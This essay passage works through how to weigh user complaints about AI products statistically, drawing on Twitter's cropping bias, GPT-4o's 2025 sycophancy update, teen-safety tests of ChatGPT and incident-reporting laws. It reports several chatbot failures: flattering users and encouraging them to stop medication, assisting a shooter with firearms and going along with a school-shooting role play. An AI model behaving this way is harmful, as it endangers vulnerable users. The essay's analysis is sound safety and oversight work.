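A test with 200 trials would probably have missed the racial bias. Even with an unbiased algorithm, chance can move the result of 200 trials by up to about 7 points either way, so an algorithm that picks the white face 54% of the time would give a statistically significant result only about one time in five. Detecting that bias four times out of five would take about 1,200 trials. Twitter's first result was therefore at most weak evidence that the complaint was wrong.

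The users were right about race but wrong about the direction of the gender bias, which favoured women. They had also complained that the algorithm cropped photos of women to show their chest or legs. Twitter looked at 100 images of men and 100 of women in which the algorithm had identified more than one area of interest. In about three of each hundred, the crop was centred not on the head but on a detail such as the number on a sports jersey. None of the crops focused on a woman's body, but with only 100 images of women, the true rate could still be up to 3%, so the users' screenshots may well have been genuine. Twitter found no sign, though, that the algorithm generally cropped photos of women this way.

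### Mechanisms and control versions

A complaint is more credible if someone can explain why the failure would recur. OpenAI published an unusually detailed explanation of this kind after its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made ChatGPT praise conspiracy theories and people's decisions to stop their medication. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the company's automated tests generally looked good before the launch. The company had also run an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with other users', and the small group seemed to like it.

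The contrary evidence came from a few of OpenAI's expert testers, who try out each model by hand and felt that this one was slightly off. They were mostly concerned about its tone and style, and none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI decided to release the update based on the positive user data, and later called this the wrong decision. It completed the rollout on Friday 25 April, recognised by Sunday that the model was not behaving as it should, and began to withdraw the update on Monday. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

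OpenAI's A/B test measured whether users liked the replies, and many people like being flattered, so a larger test would not have caught the sycophancy. OpenAI's launch process had no specific test for sycophancy, so its aggregate data were not evidence for or against the complaint.

OpenAI's explanation also involves approval. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training signals, and it believes that this and several other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial individually. The explanation is plausible, but OpenAI called it an early assessment, and explanations found after a failure can easily seem more certain than they are. OpenAI could test it by training versions of the model with and without each change and comparing how much they flatter.

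The obvious control for that kind of comparison was the previous version of GPT-4o. Suppose investigators write 300 messages in which users describe plans to stop taking their medication, and send each one to both versions. Graders who don't know which version wrote which reply then mark the ones that encourage the plan. They mark 12 replies from the new version and 2 from the old one. If both versions were equally likely to encourage the plan, a gap that large would occur only about 1 time in 80.

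Without the control, a tester who found 12 failures in 300 would know that the new version sometimes gives dangerous encouragement, but not that the update caused it. Testers also have to run the comparison before the company changes anything else. On the Sunday night, OpenAI revised ChatGPT's system prompt, a set of hidden instructions that accompanies every conversation, to reduce the flattery. Anyone who reran a complainant's prompt on Monday was testing a different system from the one the complainant had used.

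Digital Trends mentions a study involving City University of New York and King's College London, which found that the later GPT-5.2 performed substantially better on safety than GPT-4o. This suggests that GPT-4o's failures weren't inevitable for chatbots. But the two models differ in many ways, so the comparison can't identify which differences explain the improvement.

### How much the evidence should change one's mind

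An investigator will often finish with evidence that is suggestive but not conclusive. Bayes' theorem shows how to combine it with what was known beforehand:

odds of a real fault after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing this evidence if there is a real fault, divided by the probability of seeing it if there isn't. Suppose a company has looked into many clusters of complaints in the past, and 5% of them led to a real fault. The odds for a new cluster start at 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The investigator then finds that the reporters are independent and all used the same model version. If 40% of clusters with a real fault look like this and only 2% of the others do, the likelihood ratio is 20:

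(1 / 19) × 20 = 20 / 19, or a probability of about 51%

So evidence that is 20 times likelier under a real fault still leaves the question almost even, because most clusters turn out to be nothing. The starting probability matters a great deal:

| Probability before the evidence | Probability after it |
|---|---|
| 1% | 17% |
| 5% | 51% |
| 20% | 83% |

The same calculation can include reruns. If the suspected fault would make the prompt fail 1% of the time, the chance of 300 clean runs is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Without a fault, clean runs are practically certain. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 0.05, and the probability of a fault falls from 51% back to 5%. But if the suspected fault would make the prompt fail only once in a million runs, 300 clean runs are almost as likely with the fault as without it, and the probability stays at 51%.

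The likelihood ratio is easy to overestimate. An algorithm with the bias Twitter later measured in its own would choose the white face in a photo 54% of the time, and an unbiased one would do so 50% of the time. The ratio is 1.08, so a single photo in which Twitter's algorithm chose the white face was very weak evidence of bias, even though the complaint was right. Hundreds of such photos would have been strong evidence only if users had been equally likely to post photos in which it chose the other face. A repost of the first finding has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged, while a second, independent finding with a ratio of 5 would raise them from 20:19 to 100:19, a probability of about 84%.

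### A dozen silent test accounts

Common Sense Media, whose youth AI institute is partly funded by the OpenAI Foundation, ran a disputed test of ChatGPT's teenage version that shows what a small sample can establish. The most serious finding, described in its *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), concerned parental alerts. Testers linked more than a dozen new teenage accounts to parents' accounts, then wrote explicitly about suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder for between a few minutes and an hour. No alert arrived for any account. OpenAI aims to notify parents within an hour, after an employee has reviewed the messages, according to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*.

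OpenAI objects that the alerts weren't yet active, saying they take about three hours to start working after accounts are linked. Some of the test accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. Common Sense Media also says that OpenAI updated a help page to mention the delay only after seeing a draft of the findings. If so, parents who read that page earlier would have had no reason to expect the delay.

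Common Sense Media doesn't give the number of accounts with older links, but even a few would be informative. Suppose there were six. If alerts worked 90% of the time, the chance that none of the six would produce an alert would be 0.1⁶, or one in a million. If they worked half the time, it would be 1 in 64. Six accounts without an alert would therefore be good evidence that parents of newly linked teenagers can't rely on the alerts, though the actual success rate could still be anything from zero to about 39%.

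This calculation assumes that the accounts failed independently. Engadget reports that OpenAI also blames a possible technical issue for delaying messages, and one such issue could have stopped alerts from all the accounts at once. In that case the test would have found a real failure, but one that might have lasted only a few days. KJZZ's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) carries a statement to NPR in which the institute's director stood by the conclusion that the alerts are unreliable in a crisis.

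Four alerts arrived in a separate, much longer test. One account received two before the teenage version launched, three hours and three days after the first crisis-level message. Another account received two after the launch, both within an hour. Common Sense Media infers that alerts depend on weeks of worrying messages rather than on how serious any one message is.

That is possible, but the accounts also differed in other ways. The two that triggered alerts had sent hundreds of messages that psychiatrists considered serious enough for a referral, so they had far more chances to trigger an alert. They were also paid accounts, while those that triggered no alerts were free. To isolate the effect of history, testers could take accounts of the same type, link them all a day in advance, send weeks of worrying messages from half of them, and then send the same crisis messages from every account.

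The report's comparison of answers before and after the launch needs a control as well. On 201 prompts that psychiatrists had judged to need a crisis response, the share of answers that named a hotline fell from 33% to 23%. If the prompts are independent, chance would produce a gap that large about 1 time in 40. But Common Sense Media acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and late September, so the teenage version may not be the cause. Running the prompts on adult accounts in both periods would have helped, because a similar fall there would suggest that a change to the model was responsible.

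The 23% also doesn't measure the share of real teenagers in crisis who receive a hotline number. After the launch, ChatGPT gave a hotline number in 77% of its answers to prompts about suicide and self-harm, but in 3% of its answers to prompts about depression. A different mix of prompts would have given a very different average, and nobody outside OpenAI knows what mix real teenagers send.

### Deaths and the background rate

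The Gemini transcript proves that the model produced a bad output, but not that anyone was harmed. The student's sister reasonably worried that such a message could lead someone who was alone and considering self-harm to act on it. When people die or become psychotic after using a chatbot, an investigator has to consider the background rate, which is how many users would have done so anyway.

Suppose that in a year, 10 of every 100,000 users would die by suicide even if ChatGPT didn't exist. This is an assumed round number, and real rates vary widely by country, age and sex. In February 2026 OpenAI gave ChatGPT's weekly users as more than 900 million. Multiplying the two gives the expected number of deaths:

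900,000,000 × 10 / 100,000 = 90,000 a year, or about 1,700 a week

Among 900 million ChatGPT users, a suicide rate of 5 per 100,000 would mean 45,000 deaths a year, and a rate of 15 would mean 135,000. Many of these people would have used ChatGPT shortly before they died, simply because so many people use it. If only 1% had also written to it about their plans, a rate of 10 per 100,000 would mean 900 deaths a year with a distressing transcript, even if ChatGPT had never made anyone's situation worse.

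Such transcripts therefore don't prove that ChatGPT caused deaths. Comparing the seven suicides that the *Wall Street Journal* linked to long ChatGPT conversations in 2025 with the expected 90,000 doesn't show that the product is safe either. The 90,000 is an estimate of all suicides among users, whereas the seven are cases in which someone found the conversations, suspected a connection and made it public. Engadget recounts the case of Sophie Rottenberg, who died in early 2025 at 29. Her mother later found nearly 1,800 pages of conversations with ChatGPT, and neither her family nor her therapist had known how much danger she was in. If nobody had looked, her death would have been part of the larger number but not on any list of cases linked to ChatGPT.

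A large effect could also go undetected. If ChatGPT raised the suicide rate among its users by 1%, it would cause 900 deaths a year, more than a hundred times the seven on the *Journal*'s list. But if the assumed background rate is wrong by just 1 in 100,000, the expected number changes by 9,000, so no comparison with national statistics could detect the additional 900. ChatGPT could even prevent more suicides than it causes while some people still die because of what it wrote to them.

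Counting lawsuits has different problems. By October 2026, there were at least 13 over alleged harm from GPT-4o. A family can sue only if it finds the conversations, knows that suing is possible and gets a lawyer to take the case. OpenAI reported in February that a California court had coordinated several mental-health cases into one proceeding and that the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file a number of new ones, so the count was about to rise regardless of what had happened in users' conversations that month. Each suit is also an allegation until a court has heard the evidence, and OpenAI says initial filings often leave out much of the context.

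In the case of a single death, the most useful evidence is the order of events. An investigator would want to know whether the person had a plan before mentioning it to the chatbot, whether the chatbot supplied a method or discouraged them from seeking help, and how their messages changed afterwards. The answers can make it likely or unlikely that the chatbot contributed to the death, but rarely certain, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the chatbot.

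For a whole population, the best evidence would come from comparing similar people who happened to use different versions. If a faulty version raised the suicide rate by 20%, researchers would need about 430 deaths in the control group for an 80% chance of detecting it. At 10 suicides per 100,000 people a year, that means following 4.3 million people in each group for a year. It would be unethical to leave a version in use that long to find out whether it kills people, so researchers would have to rely on more common outcomes, such as emergency visits, or on the outputs themselves. OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania doesn't establish whether a version causes psychosis, because it has no comparison group and doesn't show whether the symptoms or the conversations came first.

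### The protest against GPT-4o's retirement

Users sometimes complain loudly about something other than a fault. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and the model's users protested under the hashtag #keep4o. OpenAI (2026) justified the decision by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The protest was much louder than that share would suggest. In *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that the host of a live podcast with Sam Altman mentioned thousands of messages about GPT-4o in the chat.

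The messages can't show that most users wanted GPT-4o back, because a few thousand determined people are enough to fill a chat window. The 0.1% figure is also ambiguous. Quiroz-Gutierrez takes it to mean about 100,000 people, based on an estimated 100 million daily users, but if OpenAI meant 0.1% of its weekly users, the number would be closer to 900,000. After an earlier protest in August 2025, OpenAI had restored GPT-4o only for paying customers. If one user in 20 pays, 0.1% of all users is 2% of those who could choose it. People also tend to keep a product's default model, so low use of an older one is weak evidence that nobody would miss it.

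The preference was almost certainly real. OpenAI accepted that some paying users preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style, and used their feedback to change the personality of two later models. Some users had more at stake than style. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o as It Consolidates ChatGPT Models* quotes one who called the model "a vital accessibility aid" and another who described its support for people with chronic illness, disabilities and neurodivergence. A clinical psychologist told Quiroz-Gutierrez that some people might grieve for GPT-4o as they would for a friend.

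None of this shows that GPT-5.2, the model most people had moved to, was defective. Part of what the protesters disliked was deliberate, since OpenAI had added safeguards to discourage the kind of relationship some of them had with GPT-4o. The warmth they valued may also be related to the behaviour described in the lawsuits against OpenAI. Comparing the number of protesters with the number of plaintiffs would not settle whether GPT-4o did more good than harm, because both groups selected themselves and neither kept track of the people for whom it made no difference.

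Suppose the change made ChatGPT slightly better for 99.9% of its users and took away something important from the other 0.1%. Protesters in that 0.1% would be right that ChatGPT had become worse for them, however many other users were satisfied, but wrong to claim that it had become worse for the average user.

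## When reports justify action

Even a good estimate of how often a fault occurs doesn't settle what to do about it. The decision also depends on how much people use the product and how badly each failure hurts them:

expected harm = number of cases × average severity

If people have 100 million conversations a day with a chatbot, a fault that occurs in one conversation in a million produces 100 cases a day. Estimates of the fault's average severity have to include the many cases that cause no harm. If one in 200 cases puts someone in hospital, the fault causes about one hospital stay every two days.

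A model with good test results can still produce many failures. Digital Trends reports that OpenAI's newer models followed its safety policies in roughly 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, up from 86% for an earlier model. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) calculates that over 1.35 million people a week express suicidal plans or intent to ChatGPT, which is 0.15% of 900 million users. If each of them got ten replies, and each reply independently had a 1% chance of breaking the policies, about 130,000 people a week would get at least one reply that broke them. Real conversations differ from simulated ones, and many breaches would do no harm, so this isn't an estimate of how many people ChatGPT hurts. But nobody can dismiss the remaining 1% without knowing what those replies contain.

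### False alarms and missed faults

Acting on a report makes sense when the harm it can be expected to prevent is greater than the cost of acting. If p is the probability that the fault is real, the condition is:

p × harm prevented > cost of acting

The lowest probability that justifies acting is therefore the cost divided by the harm prevented.

Suppose one user sends a company a link to a conversation in which its chatbot told them to double their next dose of a blood thinner after missing one. The company finds the exchange in its logs. If this is a real fault, it affects 100 conversations a day, and one in 200 of those leads to a hospital stay. The company values a hospital stay at $50,000, including the patient's suffering, which is crude but allows a comparison. The fault would do $25,000 of harm a day, or $750,000 if it lasted another 30 days.

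An investigation costs $20,000, so it is worthwhile if the probability of a real fault is above 2.7%. In the previous section's example, 5% of past complaint clusters had led to the discovery of a real fault. At that rate, the expected saving is $37,500, so this single report justifies an investigation.

That assumes the investigation finds the fault immediately. If it took ten days and had an 80% chance of success, the expected saving would fall to $20,000, and the company would only break even. It should therefore start with a quick, cheap test, such as rerunning realistic questions. If users have 5,000 conversations a day about this drug, the fault affects 2% of them, so 300 reruns would almost certainly produce at least one bad answer.

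The same report can justify some responses but not others. The company could block dosage answers for this drug and refer users to a pharmacist, at a cost of perhaps $1 in inconvenience for each of the 5,000 conversations. Or it could withdraw the chatbot, which would cost $10 million a day if the average conversation is worth ten cents to the user:

| Action | Cost | Harm it could prevent | Probability of a real fault needed |
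|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate | $20,000 | $750,000 over 30 days | 2.7% |
| Block dosage answers for the drug | $5,000 a day | $25,000 a day | 20% |
| Withdraw the chatbot | $10 million a day | $25,000 a day | Not justified even at 100% |

Hundreds of complaints can justify less action than this one report. Suppose 600 users complain, correctly, that since an update a chatbot ends every answer with a pointless question. The chatbot saves its users an average of ten minutes a week, and the questions waste one minute a week for each user they annoy. The company doesn't know how many annoyed users stayed silent, but even if every user were annoyed, withdrawing the chatbot would lose them an average of ten minutes a week to save one. The sensible response is to change the instruction that produces the questions.

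Someone should still read all 600 complaints, because a few may describe something worse. When GPT-4o became too flattering in April 2025, users reported both ludicrous praise for bad business ideas and encouragement to stop taking medication.

### Evidence for each step

A company needs only one specific, credible report of serious harm to open an investigation. It doesn't first need to know how often the harm occurs, because finding that out is part of the investigation.

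To justify a reversible fix, the company needs evidence that the failure recurs, such as reruns that reproduce it or several independent reports. It doesn't need to know the cause first, but it has to check whether the fix works and what else it changes. If the possible harm is irreversible, such as a death, weaker evidence can justify a restriction while the investigation continues, because the company can lift the restriction later.

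Withdrawing a product from everyone requires much more evidence. The company should have a measured failure rate among the people at risk, a comparison with what they would use instead, and good reason to think that narrower fixes won't work. Withdrawing an update is a smaller step. When OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update, users went back to the previous version, so they lost very little.

A company can also withdraw a product from one group. After testing more than 4,000 prompts, Common Sense Media's youth AI institute urged OpenAI to keep minors off ChatGPT for Teens until it was safer and to pause marketing it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026). The results are a strong reason to repair the parental alerts but a weaker reason to exclude teenagers, because some would switch to another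 chatbot or pretend to be adults. They might then lose the protections that worked in the tests, such as the refusal of sexual role play.

Mengesha and colleagues recommend a response for each of their four trend categories, including urgent investigation and possibly regulation for "Escalating", targeted protection for "Concentrating", and continued monitoring for "Mitigating". But a falling rate is a poor reason to do less, because the number of bad conversations can still rise. They estimated that it had risen for chatbots' responses to self-harm, which they classified as "Mitigating".

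### When a false alarm harms the user

Calling the police needlessly can hurt the user, whereas a needless investigation wastes staff time. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report, says OpenAI makes about 15 to 30 referrals to law enforcement a year. At a meeting in summer 2025, staff discussed around ten cases to decide on referral criteria. Investigators wanted many more referrals, while the legal team wanted more privacy for users. OpenAI argued that over-enforcement could do harm, for example by distressing a young person and their family when police arrive unannounced.

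OpenAI closed the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in British Columbia, in June 2025 after she discussed gun violence. Some employees urged it to alert the authorities, but it did not. In February 2026 she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026) describes how ChatGPT had continued to help her with firearms, including with a faulty spring in a 35-round magazine. OpenAI said it found her second account only after police had identified her as the shooter.

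Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reports allegations that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert police. The company denies the allegations but says it would refer the same account to law enforcement today.

The shooting shows how terrible a missed case can be, but not how many users OpenAI should report. If one in 1,000 users who wrote similarly about violence went on to attack someone, reporting them all would send police to 999 others for each attacker. If it were one in ten, the case for referral would be very strong. To estimate this proportion, researchers would also need to know what happened to the users OpenAI flagged but didn't refer. One was a Texas teenager who role-played shooting his classmates. According to Mint, employees know of no violence by him since.

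ChatGPT had reportedly gone along with the Texas teenager's role play for hours, advising him on where to enter the school. OpenAI could fix that behaviour without deciding whether he was dangerous. The evidence needed to change a model's replies is therefore much weaker than that needed to send police to someone's home.

### The case against reacting to every report

Companies can reasonably argue that a safeguard can make their product worse for many people to protect a few. In the first section's example, a classifier flagged about 5,090 of a million conversations, and only 90 of those were harmful. If the company ended every flagged conversation, it would interrupt 5,000 harmless ones. Showing a crisis line's number in all 5,090 would impose much less on users, so a classifier that is far too inaccurate for ending conversations can still be accurate enough for showing the number.

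The comparison should also include what people would do without the chatbot. NPR cites a Bipartisan Policy Center survey in which three in ten adults reported using digital tools, including chatbots, for their mental health. Vaile Wright, a psychologist at the American Psychological Association, told NPR that chatbots appeal to people because they are free, always available and nonjudgmental. She also said that chatbots pose risks to vulnerable people and have safeguards that can fail.

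Suppose that, out of 1,000 users in crisis, a chatbot helps 100 and harms 20. Refusing to discuss suicide would prevent those 20 harms but take help away from the 100. If 90 of the 100 found equally good help elsewhere, 10 would lose out, and the refusal would probably be worthwhile. If only 30 did, 70 would lose out, and the refusal would probably do more harm than good. A company that argues refusing would do more harm than good needs evidence of how many users would find equally good help elsewhere, and pointing out that therapy is expensive isn't enough.

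Individual cases rarely provide that evidence. Sophie Rottenberg, 29, had a therapist and a close friend but told neither how bad things were. Her ChatGPT conversations came to light only after her death, and Complex's *Sam Altman Blasted by Grieving Mother Over ChatGPT's Role* reports that ChatGPT helped edit her suicide note. Without ChatGPT, she might have confided in someone who could have helped her, or she might have told no one.

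### Why averages can be unfair to vulnerable users

Adding up everyone's benefits and harms can justify sacrificing a few people for the convenience of many. Suppose an update saves 100 million people one minute a day, or about 608 million hours a year. Someone who dies 50 years early loses about 438,000 hours. If only hours counted, the update would be worth having even if it killed nearly 1,400 people a year. Few people would accept that, and it would be no more acceptable if the people killed were a tiny fraction of a billion users.

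Defenders of averages can reply that societies already make such trades. Higher speed limits save many drivers a few minutes and kill some people. But most drivers get some of both the benefit and the risk, while someone who uses a chatbot only to write code gets a faster model with little risk of a suicidal conversation. The difference is one of degree, because a programmer can have a crisis too.

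A user's vulnerability also can't excuse a bad reply. PolitiFact's *Chatbots’ ‘friend’-like qualities draw scrutiny* covers the lawsuit by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI responded that he had shown risk factors long before he used ChatGPT, and that he had broken terms that prohibit using it for suicide or self-harm. The earlier risk factors matter for whether ChatGPT caused his death, but they don't make its replies any better. More than a million people a week write to ChatGPT about suicidal plans or intent, so OpenAI has to expect users like him.

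A practical answer is to set a maximum failure rate for at-risk conversations and require the product to meet it regardless of its overall average. Companies would still have to choose the limit and decide which conversations count as at-risk, and they would sometimes misjudge who is at risk. But improvements for programmers could no longer make up for failures among people in crisis. The same reasoning applies to AI recruitment tools, which Santoro notes may find better candidates overall while disparities by race and gender persist.

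### What current laws require

AI incident laws mostly require companies to report particular events, however rare they are. Mengesha and colleagues summarise the main ones as of May 2026:

- The EU AI Act has two reporting rules. Article 73 requires providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most powerful ones, to report them to the EU AI Office.
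- California's SB 53 applies to a handful of developers of the most advanced models. It covers catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and loss of control over a model.
- New York's RAISE Act, which applies from 2027, is similarly narrow.

An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 moved the EU AI Act's high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Santoro had written in April, before this change, that the EU's incident-reporting rules would take effect in August 2026. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so it will probably have little practical effect before December 2027. Article 55 concerns general-purpose models and doesn't depend on the new dates.

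Under an event-based duty, a company can't avoid reporting a serious incident by pointing to billions of harmless uses, and the regulator can enforce the rule without knowing total usage. But a million minor failures may never trigger a report. Mengesha and colleagues also criticise the EU's definition of a serious incident for excluding many harms that most people would call serious. Under the two state laws as they describe them, one user's suicide after a chatbot conversation probably wouldn't count.

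The reports may not help outsiders calculate rates either. EU reports go to different authorities, which don't have to combine or publish them, and neither state law requires public disclosure. The EU Act also requires providers to monitor high-risk systems in use, but it doesn't specify how to analyse the data.

California's Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, will regulate chatbot safeguards directly from July 2027, so a chatbot can fail to comply before anyone reports a harm. Its requirements include crisis referrals, parental alerts and age assurance, according to the Los Angeles Times.

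### How much companies can review

OpenAI once had little chance of noticing many of these harms. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* describes a period when OpenAI's investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not for signs of self-harm or distress. If they had found few conversations with those signs during that period, this would have been no evidence that such conversations were rare.

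By August 2025, OpenAI had a "small team" reviewing conversations in which users appeared to be planning to harm others, according to a company post quoted in Al-Sibai's *OpenAI Says It's Scanning Users' ChatGPT Conversations*. The team can ban accounts, and OpenAI may contact the police if reviewers see an imminent threat of serious physical harm. The post also said that OpenAI was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement, for privacy reasons.

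A small team can't read every conversation about suicide. At five minutes each, a reviewer can read 480 conversations in a 40-hour week. Reading one conversation from each of the 1.35 million people in NPR's figure would take about 2,800 reviewers a week, but 21 reviewers could read a random sample of 10,000 in that time. If 2% of the sampled conversations went wrong, the margin of error would be about 0.3 percentage points. A company may therefore have enough staff to estimate how often failures happen even if it can't catch every one, provided its classifier can find a reasonably complete set of at-risk conversations to sample from.

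People already read real chats for other purposes. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports, based on leaked documents, that humans read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that these prompts can include sensitive personal information. So measuring harm isn't blocked by a ban on reading conversations, but users who are uneasy about this reading may want less of it.

An *Observer* investigation, republished as Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026), found that some members of OpenAI's expert council on well-being didn't know how the company had arrived at its estimate of users with signs of psychosis or mania. The article also reports that OpenAI hasn't disclosed how it defines or detects AI-associated delusions. A spokesperson told the *Observer* that OpenAI trains its models to recognise distress and guide users towards real-world support, but this doesn't explain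 how it counts users with these symptoms.

### What outsiders need to check a claim of rarity

A company that calls a harm rare should publish enough for someone else to repeat the calculation:

| What to publish | Why outsiders need it |
|---|---|
| Reports by channel, before and after removing duplicates | To see whether a change comes from one channel or from the sorting |
| The usage total, its unit and its period | To avoid dividing conversations by users, or one month's harms by another's use |
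| The written definition of harm, with borderline examples | To see which bad outputs the company left out |
| How the company sampled conversations, including any it excluded | To judge which users the rate applies to |
| The classifier's error rates and how often reviewers disagreed | To correct the rate and calculate a realistic interval |

Suppose a company receives 400 reports in a month with 200 million conversations and announces a rate of 2 per million. It also publishes its sampling results. A classifier flagged 100,000 conversations, and reviewers judged 300 of a random 2,000 of these harmful, which implies about 15,000 harmful conversations in the flagged group. The reviewers also read 20,000 unflagged conversations and found none harmful. By the rule of three, the unflagged group could still contain up to 30,000 harmful conversations.

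The harmful-output rate is then roughly 75 to 225 per million, or about 40 to 110 times the rate the company announced. An outsider could calculate this without reading any private conversations, though they would have to trust the company's reviewers.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor proposed regular reports of this kind in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, while the EU AI Act was still a draft. For each type of harmful output, they want companies to publish its definition, how they detect it, how often users encounter it and how well the safeguards work. They note that social media companies already publish such reports, and argue that a small sample is enough because the aim is to estimate frequencies, not to catch every case. For very rare harms, a small sample is not enough unless the company samples at-risk conversations more heavily.

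Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to object to the cost, the legal and reputational risk, and the loss of commercially valuable data. Companies would need medical and legal experts, and reviewers who know many languages. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this expense is justified because AI companies already impose costs on other people. They also hope that secrecy will become more embarrassing than poor results. That seems doubtful while disclosure is voluntary, because a company that looks harder for harm will find more and appear worse than a competitor that barely looks. A legal requirement to disclose, with common definitions, would reduce this problem, and Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to act if companies won't.

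Privacy is a better objection to sharing transcripts than to publishing rates. Complex reported that Sam Altman has refused to give researchers dead users' private conversations without their consent. Laura Reiley, Rottenberg's mother, called his privacy argument "a little rich" given how much the industry relies on personal information, and said that researchers need chatbot conversations to study these harms. Her point about hypocrisy is fair, but we still don't know what a particular dead user would have wanted. Companies could ask users in advance whether researchers may read their chats after they die. They could also let outside auditors check a random sample on company systems, without taking any transcripts away.
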